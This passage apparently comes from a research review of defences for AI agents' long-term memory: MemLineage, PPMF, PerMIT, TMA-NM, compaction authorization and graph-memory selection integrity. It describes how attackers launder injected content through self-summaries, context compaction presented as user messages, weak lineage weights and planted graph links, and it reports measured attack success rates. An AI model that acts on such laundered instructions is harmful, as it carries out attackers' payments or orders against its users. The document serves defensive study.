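A lineage system can do better than Louck's argument suggests if it records links carefully. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, describe a system that signs every memory entry, adds it to a log that nobody can silently rewrite, and records which earlier entries the agent had retrieved when it wrote the new one. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the earlier entry influenced the new one. Trust levels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and a new entry takes

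trust(new entry) = the highest number among the parents whose weight exceeds τ

where τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. If the Halden page has level 3, the link's weight is 0.9 and τ is 0.3, the note also gets level 3. If no parent exceeds the threshold, the system treats the note as trusted.

That default can gradually erase an origin. For example, an agent might keep summarising its own summaries, while the model that assigns the weights gives the first link 0.9 and each later link 30% less than the one before.

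| Summary in the chain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of its link | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

With τ at 0.3, the outside label disappears at the fifth summary, which becomes trusted. Raising τ to 0.5 makes the label disappear sooner, at the third summary. Ouyang and Hou's simplest setting avoids the problem by giving every retrieved entry a weight of 1. But a note then becomes untrusted if the agent retrieved an outside page just before writing it, even if it used nothing from the page.

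In a scripted test with that setting, MemLineage stopped all three attacks that Ouyang and Hou tried, while signatures alone stopped one. In the summarising attack, the note had a valid signature but no longer had a record of the outside document behind it. Because the attacks were scripted, these results show that the mechanism worked as designed but don't estimate how often attacks would succeed. In a small test with a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex took the unwanted action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. The 95% interval for the rate with MemLineage extends to 16%.

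Ouyang and Hou also report three cases in which the default settings fail: the agent saves a note without recording its parent, the outside parent's weight falls below the threshold, or the chain of summaries gets too long. Stricter settings prevented all three failures. One of these settings blocks any sensitive action based on a note with no recorded parent, and it also blocked a genuine reminder that the user had saved directly.

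### How far Louck's comparison reaches

Louck compared five kinds of defence on eight models. The table shows how often the attacker's action went ahead, averaged across the three laundering channels.

| Defence | Direct attack | After laundering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% |
| Tracking within one session | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

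All five allowed every legitimate action that two trusted sources supported. But Louck wrote a short rule to represent each kind of defence, so the table is weaker evidence about any particular product or published system. The fourth row represents CaMeL and Fides, which control how untrusted data moves through an agent's work. Louck's version assumes that everything in long-term memory is clean, so in this test it is identical to having no defence. The result confirms that protection within a session doesn't extend to memory, but it doesn't measure how well a version adapted for memory would work. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes CaMeL and Fides as defences for agent execution in general, and its own system as a defence for persistent memory.

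The lineage row has a similar limit. Louck's rule treats a note as trusted when its link is missing, and the self-summary attack removes the link. In Ouyang and Hou's test, the link survived the summary because the software recorded everything the agent had retrieved. The 47% therefore applies to systems that lose the link or let an attacker influence its weight. Louck also tried a stricter lineage rule that blocks an action when the link is missing. It cut the self-summary attack's success rate from 78% to 0%, but it also blocked every legitimate action with an unclear origin. Echoes through a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time, and they are harder for lineage to stop because their link exists and is accurate.

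The test software gave TMA-NM the correct origin in every run of this comparison, so TMA-NM's zeros mostly confirm that Louck implemented the rule correctly.

The case against judging memories by their content is stronger. Louck had a language model score each memory for maliciousness and varied the threshold for blocking. When the software allowed every legitimate action, 26% of laundering attacks succeeded. Stopping all of them required a threshold that also blocked every legitimate action.

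PerMIT restricts what the agent reads as well as what it does. It trusts only what the user types or confirms. A separate model without access to tools searches the untrusted memory, and the main agent sees a placeholder until the user or a verifying model confirms the exact value. Jiang's team proved that an untrusted value can reach a sensitive tool only after it has been confirmed for that tool, and that hidden text can affect the agent's behaviour only through what the confirmation screen displays. They checked the core of the proofs with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics.

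PerMIT's protection for the agent's behaviour goes beyond Louck's guarantee, which covers actions but not answers. But PerMIT is looser about confirmations, which stay valid for the same value and tool. An employee who confirms Halden for one order has also confirmed it for later orders, whereas Louck's system requires approval for each order. Both systems depend on the person who confirms a value noticing if it is wrong.

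### Why filtering after the summary is too late

The Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF), by Xu, Xiao and colleagues, applies a similar limit to each claim in a note instead of the whole note:

authority(claim) ≤ the lowest authority among the sources that support the claim

PPMF gives each memory one of six levels of authority: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed or system. Before the agent uses a tool, PPMF works out which memories supplied the details of the action and compares their authority with the action's risk. Reading needs only an external source. Opening pages needs user history, and purchases, messages and password changes need a confirmation that the platform has recorded. If several memories could have supplied a detail, PPMF uses the authority of the least trusted one. It would stop the Halden order because the supplier's name came from a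 web page.

The team tested each part of the system separately to find out which ones matter. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. AgentDojo is a benchmark of office and banking tasks in which outside content is designed to redirect the agent.

| Test | Ordinary summary, no defence | Filter applied after an ordinary summary | Summary that mentions its sources, no check on actions | Full PPMF |
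|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented cases, Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7 | 86.7 | 96.7 | 0 |
| Invented cases, Llama 3 8B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| AgentDojo tasks, Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3 | 8.3 | 21.9 | 0 |

The filter searched the saved notes for signs of an outside source, but it had no effect because the summaries no longer contained any. The same kind of filter stopped every attack when the summariser had preserved the source. Mentioning the source in the note's text didn't help by itself, and attacks succeeded more often in two of the tests.

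The AgentDojo row also shows why attack success is an incomplete measure. With the small model, only 8.3% of the attacks led to the unwanted action, but in 99.0% of cases the note wrongly presented outside content as the user's history, workflow or approval. With notes written by a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate on AgentDojo was 49%. Someone who tested only for unwanted actions could approve a memory full of mislabelled notes, then see more attacks succeed after changing the model. Brackwater's two-session canary test should therefore also score whether the saved note's record still names the outside PDF.

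PPMF's zero attack success rate depends on correct records. When 10% of confirmations were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when the risk level of 10% of actions was lowered, 11.2% did. When provenance was missing for 20% of cases, no attack succeeded, but the share of confirmed, legitimate actions that went through fell to 81%.

| | If the origin is missing | What lets an outside value support a sensitive action |
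|---|---|---|
| TMA-NM | The value is untrusted | Two independent trusted sources, or approval of one exact action |
| MemLineage, default settings | The note is trusted | User approval, or a trusted source that supplies a replacement value |
| PPMF | The value gets the lowest level | A recorded confirmation for the same target |
| PerMIT | The value is untrusted | Confirmation of the exact value for one tool, which the agent can reuse |

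### Sessions that shorten themselves

An agent can lose track of where content came from before it saves anything to long-term memory. Compaction, which Dash and colleagues listed among the routes into memory, replaces a long conversation with a summary that the agent then works from.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Every time, the software inserted the summary as a message from the user. Some security tools decide what an agent may do by reading the user's latest request, and after compaction they read the summary instead.

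The team tested cases where the user had named a payee and a document gave a different payment account. Permissions based on a leading model's summary allowed payment to the document's account in 91% of cases with one permission generator and 59% with another, while permissions based on the user's own words never allowed it.

The summaries usually flagged planted instructions but rarely flagged false data. Fei and colleagues prove a limit that explains why. For any system that sees only text,

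P(accept a genuine record) − P(accept a forged record) ≤ d

where d measures how different the genuine and forged texts are. It is 1 if a reader can always tell them apart and 0 if they look the same. A forged record in the same format as the genuine ones, with equally plausible values, has a d of 0, so the system must accept both equally often. A better summary can't change this, for the same reason that a content scanner can't tell a 30-day deadline from a false one of 90 days.

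Their remedy lets the agent continue from the summary but has the security tool read the user's original messages, which the software has authenticated and kept unchanged. In 40 attacked test episodes, no unwanted action went through. The remedy can't help when the user leaves a value to a document, as in "pay the amount on the invoice", because whoever wrote the invoice then sets the amount.

In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) examined an earlier step, in which the software prepares the conversation for the summariser. Five of the nine coding agents studied turn the conversation into a single plain text, so speakers' names become ordinary text that an outsider can imitate. Their summaries attributed outside text to the user in 87% to 100% of tests. The other four agents keep the speaker in a separate field, and their rate was 0%. Most tests used each agent's real summarising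 prompt with invented conversations, and only one agent ran as a complete product. Dabirsiaghi works for the company Pixee but has published the code and data.

Codex is among the four agents that scored 0% here, although Fei's team found that it presents the summary as a user message. Both findings can be true because Codex's summary can correctly attribute a claim to a document while the software passes on the whole summary as the user's words. An operator therefore has to check both the attributions in the summary and how the software labels the summary.

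As in the AgentDojo row, Dabirsiaghi found that outside text was mislabelled more often than it was acted on. In conversations of realistic length, summaries still attributed outside text to the user every time, but the agent acted on it only about 20% to 40% of the time. A program that compared the summary's claims about the user with the user's saved messages caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly demoted 2% of genuine content.

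### Genuine records chosen by someone else's links

An attacker may be able to affect which records an agent reads even if every record keeps its correct origin. In a graph memory, the search uses links between records to decide which are relevant. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) examines graphs that several people or agents can write to. One writer's links can change which of another writer's records the search returns. The returned records are all genuine, correctly labelled and written by someone other than the attacker, so checking each record's origin would not reveal the attack.

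If the search returns the k highest-scoring records, the simplest form of the condition for a change is

score of an excluded record + score the new links add > score of the lowest record included

If the lowest included record scores 0.08 and an excluded one scores 0.07, links that raise the excluded record's score by more than 0.01 are enough to get it included. The team used a fuller version of this test, which also counts the score that other records lose, to predict which searches an attacker could change in a new graph. The predictions ranked the actual changes almost perfectly.

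In the team's test, dropping any selected record near a suspicious link was a worse defence than doing nothing. The correct record stayed in the results for 17% of attacked searches with this check and 50% without it. The attacker's links ended next to the victim's own records, so the check removed those as well.

The team proposes an "own-records rule", applied before selection, under which a link counts only if it touches a record belonging to the writer who added it. In a test on Graphiti, with facts ranked by how often people had mentioned them, an attack turned 70% of 66 correct answers wrong without the rule and only one with it. In a conversation memory with two writers, the rule didn't reduce the share of relevant records the search found, whereas blocking the other writer altogether reduced it by 17.9 percentage points. The team tested the rule on two memory systems. The rule requires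 the memory to record who added each link, which Brackwater's provenance fields for chunks don't cover.

### The price of the lowest label

If every note takes the lowest label among its sources, labels can fall but never rise without someone's approval. Suppose the staff assistant keeps one running summary for each employee, rewrites it after every session, and reads outside text in 10% of sessions. After 20 sessions, the chance that the summary has inherited the outside label is

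1 − 0.9^20 = 88%

At that point the employee's genuine preferences, which are in the same summary, can't support an order either.

Ouyang and Hou tested 13 legitimate tasks that mixed trusted and outside information. A rule that refused to act whenever outside text was present completed none of them. Checking the source of each detail separately completed nine and still blocked all 13 values the attacker supplied. In Louck's tests, removing the option to approve outside values through trusted sources left attack success at zero but reduced task completion from 96% to 77%. Attack success rates would not show either loss. Karunanidhi makes the same criticism, adding that a memory made useless by an attack can score the same as one that resisted it.

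Labelling each claim separately preserves more of the memory, but the software must then identify which source each claim came from. If a language model does this, an attacker may be able to influence the result, which is how MemLineage's weights can fail. Recording everything the agent had read is more reliable but marks far more genuine text as untrusted. Brackwater could reduce this conflict by having the assistant save short notes of one claim each right after reading the source, instead of a long summary at the end of a session.

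An employee who has to confirm dozens of harmless values a day may stop reading them, and Xu, Xiao and colleagues didn't measure that fatigue. Louck gives no figures for how often a routine action would have two independent trusted sources. Brackwater could measure both in a trial before it lets the assistant place orders.

For many uses, a low label does little harm because the agent can still recall the note. The assistant can tell the employee that a distributor's website recommends Halden, and ask before it orders anything. But allowing recall also leaves the expenses deadline unprotected. Telling a colleague that she has 90 days isn't a payment or an order, so TMA-NM, MemLineage and PPMF would all let the answer through. She would then file her claim late unless the assistant also showed her where the number came from.
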